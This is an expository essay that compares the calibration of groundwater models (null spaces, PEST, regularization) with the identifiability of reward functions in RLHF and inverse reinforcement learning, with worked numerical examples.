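Hydrologists can calculate how much of a forecast's uncertainty comes from the null space. Doherty, Hunt and Tonkin (2010), in *Approaches to Highly Parameterized Inversion*, a guide to the calibration software PEST, explain a method that draws on Moore and Doherty (2005), in *Role of the calibration process in reducing model predictive error*. It treats the forecast as a weighted sum of the parameters, with the weights in a vector y. Each weight is the sensitivity of the forecast to one parameter. The forecast error variance is the expected squared difference between the calibrated model's forecast and the true value. In the simplest case, with equal prior uncertainty for every parameter and equal noise in every measurement, it is

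σ_p² · yᵀV₂V₂ᵀy + σ_ε² · yᵀV₁S₁⁻²V₁ᵀy

The columns of V₂ span the null space. The columns of V₁ are the remaining directions, which the data constrain, and S₁ holds their singular values. σ_p is the modeller's uncertainty about each parameter before calibration, and σ_ε is the typical measurement error. The first term is the error from the null space, and the second is the error from measurement noise.

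The two rivers again give a simple example. Using logarithms of recharge and transmissivity, suppose that the modeller is initially uncertain about each by a factor of 2, and that each well gives the head with an error of 2 percent. The formula then gives these standard deviations:

| Forecast | Before calibration | With 10 wells | With 1,000 wells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head after recharge halves | Factor of 2.7 | 0.6 percent | 0.06 percent |
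| Drop in head caused by pumping | Factor of 2.0 | Factor of 1.6 | Factor of 1.6 |

The null direction is an equal increase in both logarithms. Moving along it does not change the drought forecast, so that forecast's null-space term is zero and only measurement noise remains. The pumping forecast depends only on the logarithm of transmissivity, and half of its initial variance lies along the null direction. Calibration removes the other half except for a tiny noise term, which is the only part that extra wells reduce.

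*Error and uncertainty*, a page of the PEST documentation, also states, in general terms, that calibration reduces the uncertainty of some predictions but not others. It warns against fitting the data too closely, because the noise term contains the inverse squares of the singular values, so a direction with a very small singular value can add a very large error. Modellers therefore treat such directions as part of the null space, which lowers the noise term but raises the null-space term.

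Doherty and colleagues show this trade-off in a forecast of the level of Crystal Lake during a drought. As the model used more singular values, the total error variance fell and then rose. Calibration helped mainly by reducing uncertainty about how easily water leaks through the lakebed, which the forecast depended on. The same knowledge might have been of little value for a forecast elsewhere in the model.

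Forecasts that depend on fine detail usually benefit least from calibration. In the row of cells with two measured heads, transmissivities of 500, 500 and 500 and of 250, 1,000 and 1,000 both predict that the total head loss between the wells will double if the flow doubles. But the first set puts the head just past the first interface at 9 metres, and the second puts it at 8. Gallagher and Doherty (2007), in *Predictive error analysis for a water resource management model*, point out that a calibrated parameter set necessarily leaves out real detail even when it fits the historical data acceptably. Doherty and colleagues add that this omission is often the main source of error in forecasts that are sensitive to detail. Even the best single estimate can therefore be far from the truth.

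The size of the null-space term depends on the modeller's prior uncertainty, which Doherty and colleagues say most often comes from professional judgement. If the prior uncertainty in the river example were a factor of 4 instead of 2, the pumping forecast would be uncertain by a factor of 2.7 instead of 1.6 after calibration. The modeller could not tell from the heads which was more realistic. The method also assumes that the model is roughly linear, so its results can be misleading where the set of solutions curves strongly.

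### Ambiguity tolerance

Skalse and colleagues ask a similar question about rewards, but their answer is yes or no instead of a variance. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce if developers could collect unlimited amounts, and let g(R) be the result they want from the reward, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient for this use if, for every pair of rewards R1 and R2,

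f(R1) = f(R2) implies g(R1) = g(R2)

Ambiguity in the data is harmless for a given use only if all rewards that fit the data give the same result. In that case, developers do not need to find the true reward.

The same test works for the aquifer if recharge and transmissivity take the place of the reward. The heads are enough to forecast the effect of halving recharge but not the effect of pumping. For a linear model, the test amounts to checking whether the null-space term is zero however large the prior uncertainty is. The test treats a disagreement of a millimetre the same as one of ten metres, so it is less informative than the variance for someone who can accept a small error, but it needs no prior judgement about which solutions are plausible.

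Skalse and colleagues find that many kinds of data are enough to compute an optimal policy, as long as the environment stays the same. These include numerical ratings of whole trajectories, noisy comparisons of trajectories or fragments, and demonstrations by people who act optimally or with certain standard kinds of randomness. Potential shaping does not change which policies are optimal in that environment, so the robot that earns its reward at the shelf instead of the exit still takes the best route.

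Noiseless comparisons are an exception, because they reveal only the order of the rewards. Suppose a robot can take a safe action that earns 1, or a risky one that earns either 0 or a prize with equal probability. Perfectly consistent annotators would order the three outcomes the same way whether the prize was worth 1.5 or 10. But the risky action earns 0.75 on average in the first case and 5 in the second, so the best policy changes from the safe action to the risky one.

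Finding an optimal policy also tolerates more ambiguity in the reward than most other uses do. Skalse and colleagues note that training often fails to find the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that two rewards can agree on the best policy but order the others very differently. For example, one reward might score three answers 10, 9 and 0, while another scores them 10, 0 and 9. If training settles on the second answer, it scores 9 under the first reward but 0 under the other.

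The penalty that keeps a language model close to a reference policy also reduces tolerance. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective from RLHF gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

Adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the trained policy, because it multiplies every answer's unnormalized probability by the same factor. Doubling the scores does change it. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, β is 1 and their scores differ by 1, the trained policy chooses the higher-scoring answer 73 percent of the time. If the scores differ by 2, it does so 88 percent of the time. An unknown reward scale therefore matters when the reward model is used to train a policy, but not when it is used only to pick the highest-scoring answer, since doubling the scores doesn't change their order.

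### Rewards in a changed environment

Sufficiency for an optimal policy can disappear when the environment changes. Suppose a robot pushes a cart that rolls left or right with equal probability, and the true reward is 1 in either case. A reward of −54 for left and 56 for right also averages 1, so it produces the same behaviour. If the floor then tilts slightly and the cart rolls left 60 percent of the time, the true reward for pushing is still 1 on average, but the other reward now averages

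0.6 × (−54) + 0.4 × 56 = −10

A robot trained on the second reward would avoid pushing the cart, although pushing it is as good as ever.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They consider changes to a reward that, as in the example, leave each action's average reward over the possible next states unchanged. For any true reward, a single such change can give all the actions whose outcome probabilities differ in the new environment any chosen average rewards there. If the probabilities change for enough actions, the data therefore place essentially no limits on the reward that matters in the new environment. The proof uses two equations for each of these actions, one fixing its average reward under the old probabilities and the other under the new ones. The equations always have a solution because the two sets of probabilities differ.

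The solution may require extreme rewards. If the cart rolled left only 50.1 percent of the time after the change, the rewards would have to be −5,499 and 5,501 to average −10. If all rewards had to lie between −10 and 10, the average for pushing could range only from 0.98 to 1.02 at 50.1 percent, and from −0.8 to 2.8 at 60 percent. The theorem does not limit rewards, so it is little help in predicting what happens when rewards have a known range and the environment changes slightly.

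Hydrologists have a similar result, but they can often use measurements to narrow the range of forecasts. No comparable measurement limits how much a person may care about an outcome. When recharge is unknown, any transmissivity field can reproduce the heads, so the effect of new wells can in principle be almost anything. But rainfall limits recharge. If recharge between the two rivers is 0.0005 to 0.003 metres per day, transmissivity must be 50 to 300, and the wells will lower the head by 0.17 to 1 metre.

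The theorem also depends on rewards that can vary with the next state. In an appendix, Skalse and colleagues explain that this freedom vanishes if the reward depends only on the current state and action, because the left and right outcomes in the example must then have the same reward. Demonstrations show only how often the robot pushes the cart, but an annotator who compared trajectories with a left roll and a right roll would reveal whether one outcome was much better. The theorem is therefore mainly a concern for rewards inferred from behaviour, and less for those inferred from comparisons.

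Rewards that differ by potential shaping can rank policies differently if the discount factor changes. Suppose the robot can go from its dock to the exit through the shelf, or go directly and earn 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, the route through the shelf is worth 9 under both the original and the shaped reward, so it is the better route. If the discount factor falls to 0.5, the original reward of 10 at the exit is worth only 5, and the robot should go directly. Under the shaped reward, the robot still earns 9 as soon as it reaches the shelf, so it takes the longer route. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that data that cannot distinguish between such rewards cannot guarantee the right policy after any change in the discount factor, however small, unless actions do not affect what happens next.

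*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a more favourable result. For rewards that depend only on the state and action and come from a bounded set, it gives conditions under which a reward inferred from one expert also works after small changes to the environment. It also shows that a reward that almost fits can fail badly. In its example, an expert earns 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The expert has no control over the next state in one training environment and very little in another, so the expert's behaviour looks nearly optimal even under the reverse reward, which penalizes state 1.

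In a third environment, the agent can stay in state 1 for as long as it likes. An agent trained on the reverse reward leaves whenever it can and loses about 4.8 in total discounted value, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step would be worth 10. In principle, the two training environments together determine the expert's reward up to a constant, but the reward is only weakly identified because small errors in the fit are enough to obscure its sign.

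Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to the hydrologists' formula. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and measure how sensitive each environment's best policy is to the weights. The loss in a new environment is large if its best policy is sensitive to changes in the weights about which earlier demonstrations gave little information. In their bound, the loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds of demonstrations in a given set of environments. Outside this set, they find that an irreducible bias can remain, much as the null-space term remains however many wells a hydrologist adds.

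### Answers that separate accuracy from length

A language model can meet unfamiliar cases without any change in the rules of its environment, because it may write answers unlike those that people compared. In the example of accuracy and length, the labels determined only that the two weights add up to 1. Consider two new answers, of which the first has one unit less accuracy and three units more length. The difference is (−1, 3), and each weighting gives a different gap in score:

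| Weights for accuracy and length | Score of the first answer minus the second | Predicted share of people who prefer the first |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −1 | 27 percent |
| (0, 1) | +3 | 95 percent |
| (0.5, 0.5) | +1 | 73 percent |

All three reward models fit the original labels equally well, but the first would score the more accurate answer higher, and the other two would score the longer one higher. The longer answer's score minus the more accurate answer's score is 3 − 4w1, where w1 is the weight on accuracy, so the ranking changes when w1 passes 0.75. A pair of answers that differed by (3, 3) would cause no disagreement, since the gap would be 3 under every weighting.

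If each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.5 and the equal weighting is the best estimate, the gap is 1, and the same variance formula gives it a standard deviation of 1.4. The reward model therefore provides only weak evidence about which answer people would prefer, even if it predicts the original labels perfectly.

An optimizer that uses weights of (0, 1) searches for the longest answers, many of which may be inaccurate. The error in the weights therefore steers it towards the answers for which accuracy no longer increases with length.

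### Low test error and high regret

Developers usually check a reward model on examples held out of training. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied whether a low error on such a test guarantees a good policy. They measure a policy's quality by its regret under the true reward, from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. They call it an error-regret mismatch when a reward model has a low average error but its optimal policy has high regret.

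A guarantee does exist if the data include every combination of state and action with some positive probability. For any positive limit ρ on the regret, a sufficiently small average error ε then ensures that the optimal policy stays within the limit. The error, measured as a fraction of the range of the true reward, is small enough if

ε < (1/√2) · (1 − γ) · (range J / range R) · d_min · ρ

Here range J is the difference in expected return between the best and worst policies, range R is the difference between the largest and smallest rewards, and d_min is the probability of the rarest combination in the data. The factor (1 − γ) · range J / range R is at most 1, so even if the data covered a million combinations equally, keeping the regret below 0.1 would require an average error below about 0.00000007. Fluri and colleagues show that the bound is nearly tight, and a better proof could relax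 it by a factor of at most √2.

The requirement is so strict because an average can hide large errors in rare cases. Suppose one answer in 10,000 in the data has a certain harmful style. A reward model could score that answer too high by slightly more than the full range of the reward and all the others exactly right, and its average error would still be only about 0.0001 of that range. An optimizer that maximizes the score would then choose the harmful style every time. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Such answers would almost never occur in the training data, so scoring them wrongly would hardly affect the test result.

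More varied data do not always solve the problem. If 100 harmful policies give answers that do not overlap, at least one policy's answers must make up no more than 1 percent of any dataset. Fluri and colleagues use this argument to prove that no data distribution can guarantee low regret at a given average error if there are enough separate ways to do badly. Differences in language, format and writing style could easily create enough of them.

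*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyzes the use of a reward model to select the best of several answers, and derives a bound on regret that grows with the model's largest error instead of its average error. It also reports that when the reward model is weak, a softened version of the method, which does not always keep the top-scoring answer, can reduce the damage from the model's errors.

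Policy regularization, such as a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, gives some protection. Fluri and colleagues show that if the reference policy is not already optimal for the penalized objective under the true reward, a small enough error guarantees a policy with less regret than the reference. They also show that the mismatch between error and regret can still occur if the data contain too few examples of the worst behaviour. In RLHF, it can occur if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the reference policy very rarely produces. Changing the mix of prompts does not help if the answers still come from that policy.

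The formula for the penalized policy shows why. Suppose that a bad answer has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy, that all other answers have the same score, and that β is 1. The reward model must overrate the bad answer by 13.8 points before the trained policy chooses it half the time. That error adds only 0.000014 to the average error over answers from the reference policy. If the bad answer is a thousand times rarer, the necessary error rises only to 20.7 points and adds about 700 times less to the average. A larger β would require a proportionally larger error, but it would also make the trained policy less likely to give good answers that the reference policy seldom gives.

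These results concern the worst reward model that fits, and Fluri notes that deep learning often performs better than the worst case. A network that has learned to penalize harmful answers in English may well give low scores to the same answers with emojis. The hydrologists' variance accounts for this plausibility by weighting each direction in the null space by the modeller's prior uncertainty. The worst-case analysis treats a bizarre reward model the same as a likely one, so it shows that a low average error cannot rule out a bad policy, but not how often one will result. In experiments, however, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, was a poor guide to which reward model would produce the better language model.

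## How regularization selects one solution

Many models of an aquifer may fit the heads, but the people who decide where to put a well field usually receive only one. Developers likewise often train a language model on the scores of a single reward model. Selecting one solution among those that fit requires regularization, which is an added preference or constraint. Hunt, Doherty and Tonkin (2007) argue in *Are Models Too Simple?* that every calibrated groundwater model involves some form of regularization, because the ground always varies more than the measurements can show and modellers must therefore choose some way to simplify it.

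### Zones and pilot points

The traditional method is to reduce the number of unknowns. The modeller divides the aquifer into a few zones, usually based on geological knowledge, and gives each zone a single transmissivity. If the data still do not determine all the values, the modeller merges zones or fixes some parameters at plausible values. The calibration can then have a unique best fit, but this assumes that transmissivity is uniform within each zone the modeller has drawn.

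Fixing one parameter at the wrong value can cause an error in another. In the aquifer between the two rivers, fixing recharge at half its true value halves the estimated transmissivity. The fit is still perfect, but the forecast drop in the water table at the line of wells is twice the true drop.

This kind of calibration can even make a forecast less reliable. If the modeller knew transmissivity to within a factor of 2 before calibration but recharge only to within a factor of 4, fixing recharge and calibrating would leave transmissivity uncertain by a factor of 4. *Outcomes of Numerical Groundwater Model Simplification and Calibration*, a thesis from Flinders University, found a similar effect in models that left out preferential flow features, the paths water follows unusually easily. Leaving them out did not harm some predictions, but for others calibration raised the potential error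 above the initial uncertainty. For those predictions, the thesis suggests that modellers may do better to skip calibration and rely on geological knowledge alone.

Some evidence also favours simple models. In a modelling class that Freyberg described in 1988, models with few parameters fitted the data less closely but predicted better than models with many. Hunt and colleagues cite this result but object to the usual rule of keeping parameters fewer than observations, because it simplifies models most where data are scarcest. With no data, the rule would allow no parameters, yet modellers in that position often use very detailed models and try many random parameter fields. Freyberg's result is a warning against fitting noise, which modellers can avoid by using a penalty instead of a small number of zones.

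Ghislain de Marsily's pilot point method makes fixed boundaries unnecessary. The modeller estimates transmissivity at scattered points and interpolates between them to fill every cell of the grid. This interpolation assumes that transmissivity varies gradually from point to point. *Pilot point emplacement*, a page in the documentation for the calibration software PEST, recommends using as many points as possible. If no point lies where the ground changes, calibration distorts the values at other points to compensate.

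Doherty and colleagues advise in a guide to pilot points that the detail lost through interpolation should lie in the null space, where its loss does not worsen the fit. A forecast may still depend on that detail.

### Truncated singular value decomposition

With hundreds of pilot points, the unknowns can again outnumber the observations. Truncated singular value decomposition deals with this by calibrating only the combinations of parameters that have large singular values. Hunt and colleagues point out that all other combinations keep their original values. The method therefore assumes that the modeller's first estimate was right wherever the data provide little or no information.

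In the river example, suppose the modeller starts with a recharge of 0.001 and a transmissivity of 200. These values predict a head of 0.625 metres at the midpoint, but the measured head is 1.25 metres, so the ratio of recharge to transmissivity must double. The method changes the two logarithms by equal and opposite amounts, multiplying recharge by √2 and dividing transmissivity by √2, which gives 0.00141 and 141. The product stays at 0.2 because the method makes no change along the null direction, in which both values rise by the same factor.

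Tonkin, Doherty and Moore (2007), in *Efficient nonlinear predictive error variance for highly parameterized models*, describe how such an estimate relates to the truth. For a linear model and noise-free measurements,

estimate − first guess = V₁V₁ᵀ (truth − first guess)

where the columns of V₁ are the directions that the method calibrates. V₁V₁ᵀ is the resolution matrix, and each of its rows shows how one estimate mixes several true values. For the two rivers, it gives

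estimated change in ln R = ½ (true change in ln R − true change in ln T)

and the opposite change in ln T. If the true values are 0.002 and 200, the modeller's first guess for transmissivity was correct and calibration has made it wrong, so the forecast drop in the water table goes from 0.25 metres, which is right, to 0.35. If the true values are 0.001 and 100, the same calibration improves the forecast, because the true drop is 0.5. The heads are identical in both cases. On average the forecast improves if the modeller's prior uncertainty is realistic, but that is no guarantee for a particular aquifer.

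The user decides how many combinations to calibrate and faces the same trade-off between noise and missing detail as in the Crystal Lake forecast. Hunt and colleagues add that the resulting maps can look less geologically reasonable than those from a Tikhonov penalty, which includes the modeller's idea of a reasonable aquifer.

### Tikhonov penalties and Bayesian priors

In Tikhonov regularization, the modeller states a preferred condition, for example that hydraulic conductivity should be about 1 metre per day, or that it should be the same throughout an area. For preferred values, calibration minimizes

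Σ wᵢ (measured headᵢ − predicted headᵢ)² + β² Σ sⱼ (pⱼ − preferred pⱼ)²

The first sum measures the misfit, with a weight wᵢ for each measurement. The second measures how far the parameters depart from their preferred values, with a weight sⱼ for how firmly the modeller holds each preference. If the modeller prefers uniformity, the second sum contains the differences between neighbouring parameters instead. Either way, the method assumes that the unseen ground is as close to the preferred condition as the measurements allow.

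The number β² sets the strength of the whole penalty. If it is too large, some information in the heads goes unused, and if it is too small, calibration fits the measurement errors. Tonkin and colleagues recalculate β² at every iteration, aiming for a misfit about as large as the measurement noise. For example, if readings are typically wrong by 5 centimetres, the modeller should not try to match them to within 1 centimetre.

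*A Sparse Bayesian Estimation Framework for Conditioning Prior Geologic Models* (Li and Jafarpour, 2009) mentions two alternative ways to choose the weight, both of which require extensive numerical experiments. In the L-curve method, the modeller repeats the calibration with many weights and plots the size of the penalty against the misfit. The best weight is at the corner of the L-shaped curve, beyond which a slightly better fit requires a much larger departure from the preferred condition. Generalized cross-validation estimates which weight would best predict measurements left out of the fit.

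These methods set the strength of the preference but cannot test it along a null direction, where the penalty alone determines the position of the solution, however small β is. In the river example, if the modeller holds both preferences equally firmly, recharge approaches 0.00141 and transmissivity approaches 141 as β gets smaller, the same values that truncated singular value decomposition gives. If the modeller is twice as sure of recharge as of transmissivity, they approach 0.00115 and 115, and the forecast drop rises from 0.35 to 0.44 metres. Both solutions fit the heads equally well.

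A Bayesian prior expresses the same kind of preference in the form of a probability distribution. Nolen, Pavliotis and Stuart (2010), in *Multiscale Modelling and Inverse Problems*, explain that when the prior and the measurement errors are Gaussian (bell-shaped), the most probable solution is the one that minimizes a Tikhonov objective. The weight sⱼ corresponds to one divided by the prior variance. A modeler who is twice as sure of the recharge value halves its prior standard deviation, which makes the weight four times as large.

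The full Bayesian answer is a distribution over all possible solutions. Under the assumptions of Nolen and colleagues, this distribution is unique and changes only slightly when the data change slightly, so the problem in this form satisfies Hadamard's conditions. But the data cannot correct a mistaken prior along a null direction. In the river example, with equal and independent priors for the two logarithms, calibration does not change the distribution of their sum.

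### The cost of uniqueness

A smooth solution is sometimes enough for a forecast. Nolen and colleagues study permeability that varies rapidly over very short distances. Such permeability produces almost the same pressures as a smooth "effective" permeability, so the two are hard to tell apart from pressure measurements. In their example, the smooth version also predicts the path of a contaminant particle almost correctly, as long as the scale of the variations is small enough.

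Larger structures are more of a problem. Suppose water flows along a strip of aquifer 100 metres wide, in which a gravel channel 10 metres wide runs parallel to the flow. Transmissivity is 5,500 in the channel and 500 elsewhere, so it averages 1,000 across the strip. A model with a uniform transmissivity of 1,000 gives the same head in every well and the same total flow. But if thickness and porosity are the same everywhere, water in the real channel moves 5.5 times as fast as the model predicts, so a contaminant in the channel would reach a spring in 2 years instead of the predicted 11.

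Moore and Doherty called this problem the cost of uniqueness. They showed that a model could match groundwater levels perfectly and still make predictions of contaminant transport that Hunt and colleagues called "100% wrong". PEST's *Why calibrate?* describes the calibrated parameter field as a projection of the real one onto a space with far fewer dimensions.

Tonkin and colleagues describe in detail an invented site where they knew the true conductivities. A contaminant enters a shallow aquifer, and a production well draws water from a deeper aquifer, beneath a less permeable layer. They calibrated 792 pilot points to 130 head measurements and 390 concentration measurements, all with realistic errors. The monitoring wells were near the contaminant plume, as they usually are in practice, and did not extend to the production well.

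| Model | Peak concentration at the production well (micrograms per litre) | Days until the peak |
|---|---|---|
| True conductivities | 27.5 | 1,630 |
| Uniform conductivities, before calibration | 3.0 | 4,050 |
| Calibrated model | 11.1 | 3,080 |

Calibration improved the forecast, but the predicted peak was only 40 percent of the true peak and took almost twice as long to arrive. If the safe limit were 20 micrograms per litre, anyone relying on the calibrated model would wrongly conclude that the well was safe. Tonkin and colleagues had generated many sets of conductivities and chosen one for which the calibrated model made the well look safer than it was, so the example shows that such errors can happen but not how common they are.

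PEST's documentation still recommends calibration when a decision must rest on a single parameter set. The aim is to choose the set for which the potential error is as small as possible and extends equally far above and below the forecast. This set is unique, but the documentation cautions that it is not necessarily correct.

### Normalizing rewards

Some choices among rewards are harmless because every option leads to the same behaviour. The constant C(x), which the Bradley–Terry model allows developers to add to the score of every answer to a prompt, is the clearest case. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, remove this freedom by adding a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. For each pair, training then minimizes

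−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) + η · (r(winner) + r(loser))²

where η is a small positive number. If a prompt has one pair of answers with scores of 10.5 and 9.5, the penalty moves them to 0.5 and −0.5. The gap is still 1, so neither the predicted choices nor the trained policy changes. Eisenstein and colleagues needed a common zero because they wanted to combine the scores of several reward models, for example by taking the median, which would be meaningless if each model added its own constant.

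When an answer appears in more than one pair, the penalty can slightly change the reward gaps. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, adding a constant to all three rewards cannot make both A + B and B + C equal zero. Training can then reduce the penalty further only by bringing A and C closer together. This distortion disappears as η approaches zero.

How developers use the reward also affects whether a normalization is harmless. Suppose a company withheld every answer with a score below zero. After centring, it would withhold the worse answer of each pair even if both were good, and release the better one even if both were dangerous. Potential shaping is similarly limited, because it is guaranteed to preserve the best policy only if the discount factor stays the same.

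Hydrologists make a harmless choice of this kind when they decide whether to measure heads from river level or sea level. Most of their other choices concern physical quantities. For example, head measurements may not determine the sum of ln R and ln T, but that sum has a true value that affects the yield of a well. For rewards, developers have to work out which of the directions that the data don't determine are matters of convention and which affect what a policy does.

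### Small weights, large margins and few features

Weight decay, a standard technique for training neural networks, adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights or shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The first form is a Tikhonov penalty with a preferred value of zero. In the example of accuracy and length, the labels determine only that the two weights add up to 1. The sum of squares is then w1² + (1 − w1)², which is smallest when w1 is 0.5. A very weak penalty therefore selects (0.5, 0.5), the minimum-norm solution.

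This choice depends on the units in which developers measure the features, so it is not neutral. Suppose they measure length in units twice as large. The first pair then differs by 1 unit of accuracy and 0.5 of length, and the minimum-norm weights are 0.8 and 0.4. In the original units, the weight on length is only 0.2. Accuracy now counts four times as much as length, even though the answers and labels are the same. A hydrologist can use knowledge of the local rock to justify the weights in a Tikhonov penalty, but the weights in a large neural network have no such direct meaning, so it is hard to say which rewards weight decay favours.

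Maximum-margin methods choose the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the largest margin. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) compares this with maximizing the opportunity cost, which is the value of the chosen action relative to the next-best alternative. The size of the reward must be limited, since otherwise multiplying all rewards by 10 would increase the margin tenfold. In the accuracy and length example, the reward with the largest margin again weights both features equally if the sum of squared weights is limited. The method assumes that people clearly preferred what they did to the alternatives, so it would exaggerate the preference of someone who was nearly indifferent.

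Maximum-entropy methods make an assumption about behaviour instead. They treat a person's choices as random to some degree, with better actions more likely, and look for the reward that makes the observed actions most probable. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere for anyone who does not act completely at random. It does not make the reward unique. Shehab and colleagues use an earlier result that the observed policy π is optimal in this sense for every reward of the form

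r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ E[ν(s′)]

where ν can assign any number to each state, apart from a final value of zero in problems with a fixed end. They give the example of an agent that moves from A to B, either because it likes B or because it dislikes A.

If the reward can change over time, ν can be different at every step too. Shehab and colleagues propose two priors for this case. The first favours the reward that changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each period for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour, and they prove that this gives the fewest possible changes. The second prior favours rewards that combine as few features as possible, which means minimizing the rank of a matrix (the number of independent columns). Since this is hard to solve exactly, they use an approximation that is easier to compute.

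The assumption of a constant reward can conflict with the data, so it is partly testable. With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, a fully known policy supplies 200 equations. A reward that can change at every step has 200 unknown values, and ν adds another 50, so a solution always exists and 50 numbers remain free. A constant reward has only 40 unknown values, which brings the total with ν to 90. Most policies would not fit any constant reward, so if one explains all five steps of behaviour, that is some evidence for the assumption. The minimum-norm rule in the accuracy and length example cannot be tested this way, because the line of solutions always contains a point closest to zero.

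Hydrologists also use sparsity. Li and Jafarpour describe an aquifer by the coefficients of a transform like those used to compress images, and look for a solution in which most of the coefficients are zero. In their example, the main features of a typical permeability map remain visible with only 1 to 5 percent of the coefficients. This relies on the continuity of rock formations. There is less reason to expect human values to depend on only a few features, and a preference for simplicity is even harder to justify if people's choices are irrational.

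When two features always change together, sparsity forces a choice between them without showing which is right. The rules lead to different rankings of the two new answers introduced earlier, of which the first has one unit less accuracy and three units more length:

| Rule for choosing the weights | Weights for accuracy and length, in the original units | Score of the longer answer minus the more accurate one |
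|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squares | (0.5, 0.5) | +1 |
| The same, with length measured in units twice as large | (0.8, 0.2) | −0.2 |
| Fewest non-zero weights | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | −1 or +3 |

### What a KL penalty leaves open

The KL penalty in RLHF is also a form of regularization, but it applies to the policy and does not change the reward model's scores.

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give either of the new answers, and β is 1. With weights of (0.5, 0.5), the trained policy chooses the longer answer 73 percent of the time. With weights of (1, 0), it does so 27 percent of the time. If the developers raise β to 10, the figures become 52 and 48 percent. The two policies are then almost the same, but only because both stay close to the reference policy. The stronger penalty reduces the reward's influence, whether or not the reward is right, and provides no evidence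 about which weights are correct.

A town could limit risk in the same way by pumping only a tenth of the water it had planned. The water table would then fall by 2.5 or 5 centimetres instead of 25 or 50. The town would be safer, but it would have less water and would still not know the transmissivity unless it measured how far the water table fell.

Eisenstein and colleagues point out a similar drawback for language models, since developers want the policy to move away from the reference when they can be confident the new answers are better. They also note that the answers people compared usually do not come from the reference policy. Even a policy that stays close to it may therefore give answers for which the reward model is unreliable.

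### Starting points in gradient descent

Training can select a solution even without an explicit penalty. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the training loss fastest. In the Bradley–Terry model, each pair contributes a change proportional to

(actual share − predicted share) × (difference between the answers)

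where the shares are those of people who prefer the first answer. In the accuracy and length example, the differences are (1, 1) and (2, 2), so every step adds the same amount to both weights. Their sum can change, but the difference between them cannot.

Suppose training starts with weights of (0.6, −0.2). They sum to 0.4, and training has to raise the sum to 1. It adds 0.3 to each weight and ends at (0.9, 0.1), so the difference between the weights stays at 0.8. Starting at (0, 0) leads instead to (0.5, 0.5), the minimum-norm solution. Both reward models fit the labels perfectly, but the model with weights (0.9, 0.1) scores the more accurate of the two new answers 0.6 higher, while the model with weights (0.5, 0.5) scores the longer one 1 point higher.

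Truncated singular value decomposition also leaves the combinations that the data do not determine at their original values. Hydrologists choose these values carefully because they know the values will remain. For example, Tonkin and colleagues started every pilot point at the known average conductivity of its layer. A reward model, by contrast, usually starts from a language model whose weights were trained on vast amounts of text for another purpose.

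Weight decay would pull the weights towards zero, but often very slowly. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.01, it shrinks a weight by only about 0.1 percent in 10,000 steps.

### Values inherited from pretraining

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied whether reward models keep preferences from the language models they are built on. They first compared ten leading reward models, each based on a language model from Meta's Llama family or Google's Gemma family. Each reward model scored single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

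Psychologists have compiled lists of words related to agency, such as "success" and "freedom", and to communion, such as "love" and "family". On positive prompts, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on prompts about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized. Among their ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

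These reward models came from several developers, who could have used different data and methods. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using identical preference data and training settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start. With a dataset of 77,000 pairs, it narrowed over the first 4,000 training steps and then stabilized. Each step used 16 pairs, so the gap stopped narrowing after about 64,000 pairs, before the first of two passes through the data was complete.

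In runs with different amounts of data, the gap became small only with about 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones, and still had a gap after training on more than 100,000 pairs. During training on the 77,000 pairs, their gap did not narrow and may have widened.

Pretraining may act as a prior, although Christian and colleagues did not test this. Preference data mostly compare longer answers to practical requests and may contain little information about whether "love" should score higher than "freedom". Training would then leave this part of the reward near its starting point, just as gradient descent kept the difference of 0.8 between the weights for accuracy and length. The partial narrowing of the gap suggests that the data constrain this part of the reward weakly rather than not at all, because more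 data of the same kind could not reduce a gap that lay entirely in the null space.

The experiments do not establish this mechanism. Llama and Gemma differ in architecture and size as well as initial weights, so the same data could move them in different ways. The optimizer, AdamW, adjusts the step size separately for each weight, so it can also move a model along a null direction, which plain gradient descent on a linear model cannot do. Neither an exact null direction nor weak identification would by itself explain why the gap for Qwen might widen. In a deep network, training on one kind of answer changes internal features that also affect the scores of other kinds.

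Christian and colleagues also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose output is added to theirs. These matrices normally contribute nothing at the start of training, so weight decay on them pulls the reward model back towards the original language model instead of towards zero. In hydrological terms, the pretrained model is the penalty's preferred condition.

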